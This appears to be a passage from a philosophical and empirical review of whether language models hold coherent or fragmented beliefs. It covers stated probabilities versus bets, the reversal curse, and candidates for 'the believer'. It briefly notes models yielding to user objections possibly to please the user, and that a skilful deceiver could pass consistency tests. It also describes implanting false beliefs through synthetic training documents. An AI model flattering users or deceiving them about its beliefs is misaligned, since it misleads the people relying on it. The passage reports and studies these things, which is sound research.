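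Every prompt concerns the same event, so it is also unclear what the latent number measures. It might be a credence that the patient has kidney disease, or a more general impression that the patient is unwell. The two would rise and fall together across most profiles. Terra's close adherence to the stated thresholds favours a credence, since a vague impression of poor health would not obviously enable a model to judge when a probability exceeds 20%. It is less clear what the number measures in weaker models. An experimenter could check by asking about a second illness with different risk factors and testing whether one number still predicted all the answers.

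The prompts also require the model to give its reasoning before it answers. A capable model can estimate a probability in writing, compare it with the threshold and choose accordingly. If its estimates are similar across prompts, its answers will agree. Beliefs can legitimately guide action this way, as they do in people, but the results may not apply to choices a model makes without working anything out. As with the coin tosses, written reasoning can hide divisions that appear in quicker answers. It can also change the belief itself, as Smolin and Wilder found when they branched conversations after a passage of reasoning.

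### Answers that did not fit the format

Smolin and Wilder kept a case only if software could read the model's answers to all sixteen prompts. For seven of the nine models, this removed less than 5% of cases in every domain. But it removed 37% of the Werewolf cases and 20% of the scientific ones for Llama 3.1 70B, and 19% of the Werewolf cases for Gemma 3 4B.

If failures were independent, a failure rate of about 3% per answer would be enough to lose more than a third of the cases. But a model may be more likely to break the format when a transcript is long or confusing. The remaining cases would then be the ones in which it was most likely to be coherent, so the exclusions would inflate the weak models' scores and understate the gap between them and the strong models. GPT-5.6 Terra lost no cases, so the exclusions do not affect its scores.

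An unreadable answer is still part of the conduct an observer wants to predict. A model that responds to a bet by saying, in its own words, that it won't gamble on a patient's health may have revealed something about what it values. Dropping the case treats the response as missing data, although an observer who claimed to know the model's beliefs and desires should have been able to predict it.

### Yes-or-no unknowns

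All three domains concern an event that either is or isn't the case. This makes the test much simpler, because one number is enough to describe an ordinary, undivided belief.

With more than two possibilities, a second latent number would no longer suggest fragmentation. The guest choosing a wine has credences in chicken, beef and herring. These add up to 1, so two numbers specify all three, and a coherent guest's choices would show two dimensions. To find evidence of a divided belief, an experimenter would have to show that three numbers predicted the choices better than two. In a realistic medical case with dozens of possible diagnoses, a coherent belief could have dozens of dimensions, and the experimenter would need far more than sixteen prompts to tell whether the model had one belief or several.

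More options complicate the test further. If a doctor can send a patient home, order a blood test or refer the patient to a specialist, the chance of ordering a blood test should rise as disease becomes more likely and then fall as referral takes over. Under the rule that each choice becomes steadily more or less likely as belief rises, this pattern would wrongly count as incoherent. Yamin and colleagues use a more general condition. They score each option by how much more it is worth if the patient is ill than if the patient is well, and require the average score of the agent's choices to rise with its belief. Suppose the scores are 0 for sending the patient home, 0.5 for the blood test and 1 for referral. If the chances of the three options are 70%, 30% and 0% at a low credence, 20%, 60% and 20% at a medium credence, and 0%, 30% and 70% at a high credence, the average score rises from 0.15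 to 0.5 to 0.85. The agent passes even though its use of blood tests rises and then falls. An experimenter who did not know the agent's utilities would have to find scores that make the average rise, and with enough options many sets of scores may do so.

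## Language models whose stated probabilities and choices disagree

Smolin and Wilder inferred each belief from many answers at once. Other researchers have asked a model for a probability, offered it a choice, and found that the two often conflict. To judge such a conflict, they need to know how the choice should depend on the stated probability, which is hard to specify without knowing the model's utilities.

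### Two conditions on a stated probability

Yamin and colleagues test whether a model's stated probabilities meet two conditions on a rational agent's beliefs. The beliefs must contain all the information about the outcome that the agent uses in choosing, and the agent must become more inclined to diagnose a disease as it becomes more confident that the patient has it. Neither test requires knowing the agent's utilities. Suppose a model states a 40% chance of heart disease for each of a hundred patients, then diagnoses the disease in fifty of them. If 60% of those fifty have the disease, and only 20% of the others do, the model used information in its diagnoses that its stated probabilities left out.

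Both conditions are necessary. A model that picked its probabilities and diagnoses at random would meet the first, because its diagnoses would contain no information about the patients for its reports to leave out.

Yamin and colleagues prove that no further condition can be tested without assumptions about utilities. A model that meets both conditions behaves exactly like some agent that sincerely holds the stated beliefs and chooses with a little randomness, but a sufficiently skilful deceiver could also meet them.

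### Diagnoses that add to the reports

The researchers tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. They sampled 200 patients for each of four conditions, using real records for heart disease and diabetes, and a paediatric expert's probability models for feverish and crying children. The model stated a probability in one conversation. In another, it diagnosed the patient as ill or well, or declined to diagnose. The researchers repeated the questions five times.

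In all sixteen combinations of model and medical condition, the diagnosis contained information about the patient's true state that the stated probability did not. Yamin and colleagues predicted the true state from the stated probability alone, then added the diagnosis as a predictor. This reduced the squared error by an average of 15% for Llama and 5% to 6% for the other models, but the reduction was clearly above zero in only eight combinations. The models did better on the second requirement. Nine combinations met a strict version of it, six were consistent with a weaker version, and only Llama on fever clearly violated it.

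Random error in the reported probabilities could produce the first result. Suppose half the patients have a 20% chance of disease, the other half have a 60% chance, and the model's credences match these chances. It diagnoses disease in everyone in the 60% group and no one else, but when asked for a patient's probability, it randomly gives the other group's figure a fifth of the time. Among patients for whom it reports 20%, those it diagnoses with disease are then three times as likely to be ill as the rest, even though the model has only one credence about each patient.

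Reasoning separately about the probability and the diagnosis could have the same effect. In two models, Smolin and Wilder found that about half the variation in the probabilities stated for a single case depended on which passage of reasoning preceded them. A diagnosis from a new conversation may therefore disagree with a probability stated in another, even though both come from the same model. Averaging several stated probabilities for each patient before comparing them with the diagnoses would reduce this problem.

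The first condition also assumes that the value of a diagnosis depends only on whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model underestimates the risk for older patients but diagnoses them more readily because it considers delay more dangerous at their age. Its diagnoses would then add information about who was ill without revealing any hidden belief.

Noise may be enough to explain the small differences for GPT-5 and DeepSeek, but poor self-report is a better explanation for Llama. When the researchers told Llama that squared error would determine its score, its stated probabilities changed by much more than they did when the researchers repeated the original question. The other models' changes were about the same size as their ordinary variation. To support fragmentation, an experimenter would have to identify a fact, such as an abnormal heart trace, that regularly affected the diagnoses but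 not the stated probabilities.

### Informative reports and correctly scaled reports

Yamin and colleagues also recalibrated the stated probabilities to match how often patients were ill, but the diagnoses still added information. A report can be informative even if it is on the wrong scale, and recalibration can correct only the scale. In this example, four groups of patients are the same size and the model's credences about them are accurate.

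| Group | Credence that guides choices | Report that is twice too high | Report that is always the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 10% | 16.25% |
| B | 10% | 20% | 16.25% |
| C | 20% | 40% | 16.25% |
| D | 30% | 60% | 16.25% |

The reports in the third column rank the groups correctly but are systematically too high. The reports for groups C and D both exceed one third, the threshold for accepting a bet that wins two points or loses one, so an observer who took them literally would expect the model to accept such a bet on a patient in either group. The model declines because its credences are below one third. An observer who had learned from earlier cases to halve the reports would predict this correctly.

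The reports in the last column are about right on average, since 16.25% of all the patients are ill, but they are the same for every patient. If the experimenter tells the model to screen anyone with at least a 15% chance of disease, it will screen groups C and D. A quarter of those patients are ill, compared with 7.5% of the patients it doesn't screen. Recalibrating the identical reports couldn't recover this difference.

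The doubled reports meet both of Yamin and colleagues' conditions. Someone could take them to be the model's real beliefs and explain the refused bets by loss aversion. If the prize is two points, that explanation requires a lost point to matter four times as much as a point won. If the prize is nineteen points, a lost point has to matter only about 2.1 times as much to explain the same doubling. Varying the prize can therefore help an observer distinguish a badly scaled report from constant loss aversion.

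In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict whether they would succeed at a task. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail.

### Bets against a model's own forecast

The clearest conflicts between reports and bets come from *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tested seven models on questions about future events from the forecasting site Metaculus: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral Small, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash. They measured confidence both by asking the model for a probability and by using the probability it assigned to answering "T" rather than "F".

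In a separate prompt, the researchers gave the model $100 and the market's probability, and told it to bet in line with its beliefs to maximise either its money or the logarithm of its money. Under both goals, the better side is "yes" if the model's credence exceeds the market's probability and "no" if it is lower. No model chose the side favoured by its own forecast more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models chose the other side in most cases. When the goal was to maximise the logarithm, most models' bets were further from the best bet than a bet of $0.

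Chance doesn't explain this well, because the direction of each model's bets under one goal correlated at about 90% with their direction under the other. A fragmented model could behave this way if one credence guided its forecasts and another guided all its bets. But a model that made the same mistake under both goals would also bet consistently.

The market's probability is another difference between the prompts. It appeared when the model placed a bet, but not in the example that Pal and colleagues give of a request for confidence. A sensible forecaster might revise their opinion after seeing it. Suppose a model's credence is *c*, the market's probability is *m*, and the model moves a fraction *w* of the way towards the market. The remaining difference is

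[*c* + *w*(*m* − *c*)] − *m* = (1 − *w*)(*c* − *m*).

This has the same sign as *c* − *m* unless the model adopts the market's view completely. Partial deference therefore makes the bet less attractive but does not change which side is better. Complete deference makes the two sides equally good, so a slight preference for either could determine which side the model bets on.

A simpler possibility is that the models backed the outcome they thought more likely, even when its price was too high. Pal and colleagues first tested the models on a fair coin, with the market's probability of heads at either 25% or 75%. Six of the seven always chose the right side. This suggests that they were not just following the market, but it does not rule out backing the likelier outcome, because neither side of a fair coin is likelier. Changing the price of the same event could separate the explanations. For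 a model that states a 70% chance, they predict:

| What guides the bet | Price of 20% | Price of 60% | Price of 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stated credence of 70% | Yes | Yes | No |
| A separate credence of 30% | Yes | No | No |
| Backing the outcome it thinks likelier | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Backing the market's favourite | No | Yes | Yes |

Until someone runs this test, misused instructions seem the best explanation, since they account for consistent bets without a second belief.

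### Searching for an answer and giving way

Pal and colleagues also gave the models trivia questions and a search tool, to be used only if they were unsure. They checked only whether a model searched less often as its confidence rose, without assuming that "unsure" meant any particular probability. They measured this with a rank correlation in which +1 is perfect. Most correlations were positive but moderate. They were close to zero for Mistral's stated confidence and for the confidence measured from Llama's output probabilities.

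Badly scaled reports can't explain these low scores, because a rank correlation depends only on order. The model could be reporting its confidence poorly, for instance by saying it is 95% sure of almost everything, or it could be deciding poorly when to use the tool. The researchers could test the second explanation by telling the model how likely its answer was to be right and checking whether it then searched at the right times.

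*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which models often stated their uncertainty accurately but acted as if mistakes carried almost no penalty, even when the penalties were severe. Their beliefs may be fragmented, but a strong tendency to answer would produce the same behaviour.

In Pal and colleagues' third test, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. The models were moderately more likely to stand by answers in which they had more confidence. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were the most consistent, while the two Gemini models did no better than the small open ones. Asking the open models for a confidence rating at the end of their first answer improved consistency by 0.19 when the researchers measured confidence by sampling repeated answers.

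Stating the rating may have made the model's confidence available when it decided whether to give way to the objection, much as a cue does in cases of fragmented belief. But asking for a short answer also improved consistency, by 0.10, and neither instruction had much effect when the researchers used output probabilities instead. The objection is also both evidence and social pressure, so a model may give way to please the user. An experimenter could separate the two by attributing the same objection to a source that the model treats as unreliable.

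The methods of measuring confidence show the difference between information and scale. Output probabilities were worse calibrated than stated probabilities, with an average calibration error of 0.43 against 0.13, but they were more consistent with behaviour, averaging 0.47 against 0.36. The comparison is rough because the researchers did not use stated probabilities in the test with the objecting user.

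### Reasons that only partly match choices

The reason a model gives for a choice can also be inaccurate. Freedman and Toni had GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B choose between pairs of drugs, policies or software tools, both with and without extended reasoning. A simple formula predicted about four fifths of the models' new choices, but the attribute a model named as most important was the most influential one in the formula only 61% of the time.

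The 25% that guessing among four attributes would give is too low a baseline for judging that 61%, because the main driver always favours the option that the formula predicts. If the ratings are sampled evenly, the option that is better on more attributes is better on one in 24% of problems, two in 60% and three in 16%. A model that chose this option and named one of its advantages at random would name the main driver about 0.24 + 0.60/2 + 0.16/3 = 59% of the time. This falls to about 48% after allowing for the fifth of cases in which the model and the formula choose different options.

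Some of the mismatches may have occurred because the two leading attributes contributed almost equally. The model and the formula disagreed in 42% of cases in the quarter where those two contributions were closest, and in 11% of cases in the quarter where they were furthest apart.

The question is also ambiguous. Suppose a model gives safety a weight of 1 and efficacy a weight of 0.8, and the drug it chooses is one level safer and two levels more effective. Efficacy then contributes 1.6 to the choice and safety contributes 1, but the model might name safety because it gives safety more weight in general.

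Freedman and Toni also removed attributes from the prompts. In 314 cases where the model and the formula named different attributes, removing the one the formula named changed the model's choice 59% of the time, and removing the one the model named changed it 36% of the time. Some of these changes were noise, since the model's answers disagreed about 27% of the time when the same problem was repeated, sometimes with the attributes or options reordered. But the difference between 59% and 36% favours poor self-report over noise alone. It gives little support to fragmentation, because the model saw every rating and its choices followed a regular pattern.

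### Reports that conflict with other reports

Stated probabilities can also conflict with each other. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, measure how far a model's response to new evidence departs from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability. Suppose a model puts the chance of a disease at 10%, and says that a test is positive for 80% of ill people and 20% of healthy people. After a positive result, its probability should be

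(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 31%.

If the model says 60% when its own figures imply 31%, its answers are inconsistent. Chen and colleagues found that models were nearly Bayesian under some ways of presenting evidence but seemed to use a learned heuristic under others. The heuristic often led to better performance on later tasks than exact calculation did. This could happen in the example if the test is really positive for only 5% of healthy people, because the correct answer would then be 64%, which is closer to 60% than to 31%.

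One explanation is that the model can use information about the test even though it reports that information badly when asked for an error rate. But this result concerns how stated probabilities change, so it is not evidence that reports and choices conflict. The model might bet exactly as someone with a credence of 60% would. An experimenter could check this by offering the same bets before and after the test result.

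Yamin and colleagues found that the models whose stated probabilities best matched their choices did not necessarily have the probabilities most consistent with each other. They compared each model's overall probability of disease with the average of its probabilities for subgroups of patients, weighted by the size it gave each subgroup. These should be equal, but often were not.

More recent models' stated probabilities and choices can agree much more closely. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) reports a similar test of seven models, with average discrepancies of 0.08 in log-odds for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.12 for Claude Opus 5.5. A discrepancy of 0.08 is the difference between 30% and about 31.7%.

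### Why one inferred number can still predict choices

A single inferred number can predict capable models' choices well despite these conflicts, partly because the studies measure different things. Yamin and colleagues test whether a stated probability leaves out any information that affects a choice, while Smolin and Wilder measure how much of the behaviour a belief predicts. A stated probability can leave out some of that information and still predict choices very well. Wilder, who worked on both papers, describes strong models as "pretty close (though not 100%)" to meeting the conditions.

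Smolin and Wilder use a model's earlier answers to estimate how strong its belief must be before it bets, so they can predict the choices of a model that always bets only at unusually good odds. Pal and colleagues instead compare bets with the best bet for someone who takes the stated probability literally, so they would count many of the same model's refusals to bet as mistakes.

Model strength also matters, but it only partly explains the disagreement. Llama 4 Scout had the largest average gap between reports and diagnoses, and most of the models Pal and colleagues tested are much weaker than the best ones Smolin and Wilder tested. In Pal and colleagues' tests, consistency correlated with task performance at 0.51 on average, but with calibration at only 0.17. Both figures are uncertain because they come from only seven models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was sometimes less consistent than much smaller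 models.

The tasks also differ. Smolin and Wilder repeat the same facts about a case in every prompt, while Pal and colleagues add a price, a search tool or an objection when the model has to act. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026), which tests models on games such as simplified poker, also gives them different information in its two prompts. The belief prompt told models to assume an opponent that nobody could exploit, but the move prompt did not describe the opponent. Where moves depended on the state of the game, Qwen's and Mistral's moves followed their stated beliefs more often than chance would predict, by 0.19 and 0.17, while OLMo's did so slightly less often than chance. Some of the remaining disagreement may not be a real conflict, because the two prompts may have led a model to imagine different opponents and form a sensible belief about each.

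## Divided information in language models: one believer or several

Chance, badly scaled reports and misread instructions can explain many conflicts between models' stated probabilities and their choices. Clearer evidence of divided information comes from facts linking two things, which a model can state when asked about one of them but not when asked about the other.

### The reversal curse

GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked it for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it gave the right name 79% of the time. When they asked for the child of each parent it had named correctly, it succeeded in only 33% of cases, even though they allowed ten attempts at each question and counted one right answer as a success.

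Because they could not inspect GPT-4's training text, Berglund and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time*. Each fact appeared in thirty paraphrases, always in the same order. The model's accuracy on new questions depended almost entirely on that order:

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
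|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

After training on sentences that put the name before the description, the model gave the right name no higher probability than a random one when prompted with the description. Yet language models can easily reverse a fact that appears in the prompt, so they are capable of the inference.

"Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time*" and "the director of *A Journey Through Time* was Daphne Barrington" are true in the same possible worlds. On a coarse-grained theory of belief, they therefore have the same content, yet the model can use that content to answer one question but not the other. When the researchers reversed the order of the name and the description in the training sentences, the failures moved to the other kind of question, so an observer who had read only the training text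 could have predicted which questions the model would fail.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) traces the failure to the usual method of training, in which a model learns to predict each word from the words before it. A sentence that begins with Barrington's name trains the model to predict the film from the name, but does not directly train it to predict the name from the film. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that a simplified model trained only on facts in one order is no more likely to give the right answer than any wrong one when a question reverses that order.

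### Stored facts that models cannot recall

By early 2026 the failure was much less complete but had not disappeared. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested thirteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they showed it the original passage, cut off before a name, and asked it either to continue the text or to answer a question about the fact. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts.

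But without reasoning in writing first, the same models could not recall 25–33% of the facts. This figure overstates how many facts the models could not access, because Calderon and colleagues counted a fact as recalled only if a model usually answered all four of their questions about it correctly, two in each direction. Still, the models did worse on reversed questions, except when those questions were multiple choice. When the models reasoned first, they recalled 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly.

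These results suggest an access table like this one for a fact that a model has trouble reversing:

| Choice condition | Credence that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk |
|---|---|
| The prompt names Oasis and asks for the club | High |
| The prompt names the club and asks for the band | Low |
| The prompt names the club and lists Oasis among four bands | High |
| The prompt names the club, and the model reasons first | High for some facts of this kind |

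The table resembles the contrast between recognising and recalling a phone number, but the multiple-choice result may have a simpler explanation. The options include the word "Oasis", the cue from which the model learned the fact. The model could check each band in turn by recalling where it first played. Written reasoning might help in the same way, if the model lists bands from Manchester and then checks them. If so, success depends on whether the name "Oasis" has appeared, not on whether the task is recognition or recall.

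Direction may not be the right way to divide every model's information. *DiffER* (2026) examines diffusion language models, which fill in missing words across a passage instead of writing from left to right. One such model almost always answered questions like "Who is A's parent?", which matched the wording it had trained on. It did much worse on "Whose child is A?", although that question starts from the same person and has the same answer. A table with one row for each direction would predict success on both questions, so experimenters need to vary wording and direction separately.

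All of these tests ask for facts, so the table should also be tested on choices that a fact should guide. Suppose a museum selling a piece of the Boardwalk's stage asks a model which band's fan club to contact first. In another conversation, an Oasis fan spending an afternoon in Manchester asks which former venue to look for. If the table is right, a model that answers without reasoning should name the Boardwalk for the fan but fail to name Oasis for the museum. It should name Oasis once the museum supplies a list of fan clubs that includes the band's. The experimenter should choose facts that the model failed to reverse in earlier questions.

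### When both directions work

A model can also answer questions about a fact in both directions without storing the fact as a single record. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examines training methods that hide some words in a sentence and make the model restore them. On facts about fictional celebrities, these methods raised accuracy on reversed questions from near zero to 86.4% in one model and 45.0% in another. Accuracy fell to zero if training never required the model to restore the name that came first.

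Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the models' internal activity for a fact and its reverse. The two patterns were far apart, and a simple statistical classifier could not reliably distinguish steps between a fact and its reverse from steps between other pairs of facts. The researchers take this as evidence that the models had stored two separate entries, though they allow that a more complex link might exist.

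An access table for such a fact would have a high credence in both rows, and an observer with only the model's answers would see no division. The division might reappear when the fact changes. An experimenter could retrain the model on sentences saying that Barrington directed a different film, always with her name first, and then ask who directed *A Journey Through Time*. If the model still names her, the two entries no longer match. Berglund and colleagues cite earlier work in which a technique for editing facts inside a model changed them in only one direction.

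### Stating a fact and judging a sentence

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has reported another case in which similar answers have different sources. According to The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"*, which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, Claude uses one mechanism for the fact that bananas are yellow and another, unconnected one to confirm that the sentence "Bananas are yellow" is true.

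*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes a mechanism for judging answers in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The researchers asked the model whether the Second World War ended in 1776, 1945 or 1865. An internal signal for "correct answer" was active on 1945, and the model chose the option that carried it. When they weakened the signal on 1945 and added it to a wrong option, the model's answer changed. But the signal seems to depend partly on a representation of 1945 as the year the war ended. A model may therefore judge answers by a separate route that still draws on the same information.

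An access table for the colour of bananas would have one row for stating the colour and another for judging the sentence "bananas are yellow", with a credence near 1 in each. Using a separate route for each task is not enough for divided belief, since Elga and Rayo's tables record what information is available and not how a system retrieves it. To show a division, an experimenter could disrupt the route for judging sentences, then ask the model to mark a pupil's worksheet that says bananas are yellow and to choose a paint for a picture of a banana. If only the marking changes, the two rows can vary independently. Facts for which the undisturbed model states one thing and endorses another would be better evidence, because the experimenter would not have created the division.

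Josh Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, draws a stronger conclusion by comparing a model to a book. If page 5 recommends pizza and page 17 recommends pasta, he says, it makes no sense to ask what the book really thinks. The comparison suits a model whose answers on one topic vary without any pattern, because nobody could predict page 17 from page 5. It fits less well for the strongest models that Smolin and Wilder tested, since one number per patient predicted most of those models' answers.

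### Facts implanted by training

Experimenters rarely know how a model learned an ordinary fact. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, avoided this problem by implanting 24 false facts, one at a time, and checking how far each one spread. In their most successful method, they trained a model on 40,000 AI-written documents that took the false fact for granted, such as news articles and textbooks, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. Most of the tests used Llama 3.3 70B.

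One false fact was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Without mentioning baking temperature, the researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries and estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. Another language model judged whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one. After training on the documents, the model used most of the false facts in all three kinds of task. It also kept to most of them when the researchers told it that its training had included something false and asked what it actually believed.

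Directly editing the model's weights worked less well. It often changed one consequence of a fact and left the others alone, so describing the edited model would require an access table with many small rows. When told the false fact in a carefully written prompt, the model applied it widely but often abandoned it when challenged.

The division was clearest for a claim that contradicts basic science. After training on documents saying that gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model used that law to solve physics problems, but it identified the law as false when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that stated it.

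| Choice condition | Credence that gravity follows an inverse cube law |
|---|---|
| Solving a physics problem | High |
| Looking for errors in a text that states the law | Low |

The model probably kept its original knowledge of gravity, which the request to find errors made available. The request also implies that there are errors, but this cannot be the whole explanation. When Slocum and colleagues made the same request about their other implanted facts, the models usually failed to find the falsehood unless it was one of the least plausible.

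It is less certain that the model believed the inverse cube law while solving problems. It may have been writing physics in the style of its new training documents. A bet could help settle this. When two objects move twice as far apart, the force between them falls to a quarter under the true law and to an eighth under the false one. The experimenter offers one point if a real measurement would show less than a fifth of the force remaining, and takes one point otherwise. One copy of the model receives the offer after solving an unrelated problem about orbits, and another after correcting unrelated errors in a physics text. If the table is right, the first copy should accept and the second should refuse. If both refuse, the model probably never relied on the false law outside textbook exercises. If both accept, the model has low credence in the false law only when the text it is correcting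 states that law.

### Candidates for the believer

In these tables, the trained model counts as the believer, but most of the answers came from separate conversations, and the same weights can run thousands of conversations at once. In "What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models" (2025), David Chalmers asks which entity a user is talking to. Beckmann and Butlin's "Where is the Mind?" (2026) sets out Chalmers's argument and then defends some alternatives.

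Chalmers rejects the trained model as the thing a user talks to because it is an abstract mathematical function, it does not change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently across contexts that no single character fits it. He also rejects any particular piece of hardware, because a provider may process one message in New York and the next in Texas, while a single chip handles many conversations at once. The remaining candidate is the instance, meaning the model as it runs in one conversation. But some chatbots switch models partway through, and Chalmers wants the user to have been talking to one thing throughout. He therefore settles on the "thread", a series of instances in which each takes over the conversation from the one before.

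Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman reach a similar view from interpretationism in "What Does ChatGPT Want?" (2025). They look for entities whose behaviour an observer can predict by attributing fairly simple and coherent beliefs and desires to them, without dividing the system more finely than necessary. Beckmann and Butlin report that they find instances pass this test but the trained model fails it. An instance tends to be helpful, honest and harmless, and pursues whatever goals its prompt gives it.

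Beckmann and Butlin defend the instance by looking at how a model works. As it processes each word, the model stores intermediate results that it uses to produce later words. In one experiment, Claude had to write a second line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". A representation of the word "rabbit" became active before Claude began the line, and influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. If a different model took over after Claude wrote "His hunger", it would have to reread the text and build its own results, and it might end the line with "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a conversation that switches models in this way has two minds in succession.

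This matters for belief when the two models assess the same evidence differently. Suppose a conversation switches from a model with a credence of 0.6 that a patient has kidney disease to one with a credence of 0.3. On Chalmers's view, a single believer has halved its credence without learning anything. If each instance is a separate believer, the two believers have different credences and neither has changed its mind.

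### Personas

Beckmann and Butlin think a persona might be a better candidate than a model or an instance. They use "persona" to mean a stable set of dispositions that an observer can recognise as a character with broadly coherent beliefs and values. The helpful assistant is the main example, because developers train for it. Another persona appears in some long conversations where users press a model to examine its own experience until it describes itself as a conscious being. Chalmers calls this character "Aura".

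On one version of the view, there is a new believer whenever the persona changes within a conversation. On the other, each persona is a single believer across all the conversations where it appears, so the assistant has one set of beliefs and Aura has another.

The most relevant evidence about belief is a direction in a model's internal activity that tracks whether the model treats a claim as true. Beckmann and Butlin cite work finding that which claims are represented as true along this direction can change with the persona. But asking the assistant to play Charles Darwin leaves such representations largely intact, so a role of this kind would not count as a separate believer.

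They also tried to change a persona without changing any of the text. They took a conversation in which the model Qwen 3 32B had come to speak as Aura, and shifted the stored results for its own earlier words about 15% toward the assistant. They then asked "who are you?" ten times. The model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time with the original results, and a language model every time with the altered ones. This suggests that a persona lasts through a conversation partly because the model draws on its own earlier states.

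One objection to counting each persona as a new believer is that the new persona has access to everything the previous one worked out. If the assistant has concluded that a patient is probably ill, the Aura persona can use that conclusion a few messages later. Beckmann and Butlin compare this with Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose character changed after an iron rod passed through his brain. Gage kept his memories, and people usually say that he survived with a different personality. Beckmann and Butlin accept that this continuity counts against the view.

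### Branching one case into many conversations

Smolin and Wilder measured how much conversations about the same case differ. They chose thirty cases in each of their three domains and had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each case five separate times, without asking for a number. They then copied each passage of reasoning and asked for a probability five times. This gave 750 answers per model in each domain.

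To analyse the answers, they calculated the share of the variation within a case that comes from differences between passages of reasoning:

variance between passages / (variance between passages + variance within passages).

The share was typically around 0.5, so answers depended on the reasoning but still varied considerably when the reasoning was the same. Suppose that, for one patient, the average answer has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across passages, and answers following the same passage also have a standard deviation of 10 points. The share is then 100/(100 + 100) = 0.5. Two answers typically differ by about 14 points (√200) if they follow the same passage and by 20 points (√400) if they follow different ones.

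A share of 0.5 does not measure how large the differences are. It would still be 0.5 if both standard deviations were 1 point, and an observer could then safely ignore the passages. So Smolin and Wilder also repeated their main prediction test with twenty passages for each case. They used answers that followed one passage to predict answers that followed either the same passage or a different one. Answers from a different passage usually still helped, but answers from the same passage generally helped more, sometimes much more.

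The success across passages is some evidence for beliefs that belong to the trained model, but every instance had read the same facts about the case. Two doctors who read the same file would often agree too, and nobody would treat them as one believer. A good control would be to predict Gemma's decisions from DeepSeek's probabilities. If these worked as well as probabilities from another Gemma conversation, the agreement would come from the shared facts and not from anything particular to Gemma.

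### Inconsistency or disagreement

Suppose two instances of a model reason separately, and one puts a patient's chance of kidney disease at 55% while the other puts it at 30%. A trader offers the first instance a ticket that pays 100 points if the patient is ill. The first instance will buy it for 50 points, since by its estimate the ticket is worth 55. The second will sell the trader an identical ticket for 35, since by its estimate the average payout is only 30. If the patient is ill, the trader collects 100 points from the second instance and pays 100 to the first, so the trader keeps 15 points either way.

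If the trained model is the believer, it was certain to lose 15 points, which is a standard sign of incoherent credences. If each instance is a believer, two believers disagreed, and each made a trade that it expected would gain it 5 points. The answers are the same under both descriptions, which differ in whether the instances' gains and losses should be added together.

The choice of believer does not affect every case in this way:

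| Observation | The trained model is the believer | Each instance is a believer | Each persona is one believer across conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two passages of reasoning lead to 55% and 30% | Inconsistency | Disagreement | Inconsistency, since the assistant gave both answers |
| A user argues a model out of a claim that it accepts in every new conversation | Inconsistency | One instance changes its mind | Inconsistency, or disagreement if the persona has changed |
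| A model can name the club from the band but not the band from the club | Divided belief | Divided belief | Divided belief |

The second case is common. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) challenged models on basic claims in science, history, geography, biology and mathematics. Most failed to maintain a stable view of the world, and even the more stable recent models eventually gave up key claims. If the believer is the instance, it is worryingly easy to persuade, but it need not hold contradictory beliefs at any one time.

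The reversal curse remains a division within one believer because an instance has dispositions to answer questions nobody has asked yet. At the start of a conversation, a single instance is disposed to name the Boardwalk if the user mentions Oasis, and to fail if the user mentions only the Boardwalk. An experimenter can reveal both dispositions by copying the conversation and asking each copy a different question. The same is true of the model trained on the inverse cube law. Assigning beliefs to instances therefore removes some apparent inconsistencies, but the best evidence of fragmentation remains.

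In the patient's case, however, the experimenter should make the copies after the reasoning. Before the original instance reasons, it might reach 55% by one line of thought or 30% by another, depending on chance. This looks more like an unsettled opinion than a divided one.

### What would favour one description

For an interpretationist, the main consideration is how much prediction improves when an observer keeps separate credences for each instance. The observer could write the log-odds of an instance's credence as

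*m* + *d*,

where *m* is shared by all of the model's conversations about a patient and *d* belongs to one conversation. If *d* is nearly always small, assigning a belief to the trained model is simpler and loses little. If *d* often changes which bets an instance accepts, the observer should treat instances as separate believers. Smolin and Wilder expected the answer to lie between these extremes, and their results with both models suggest that it does.

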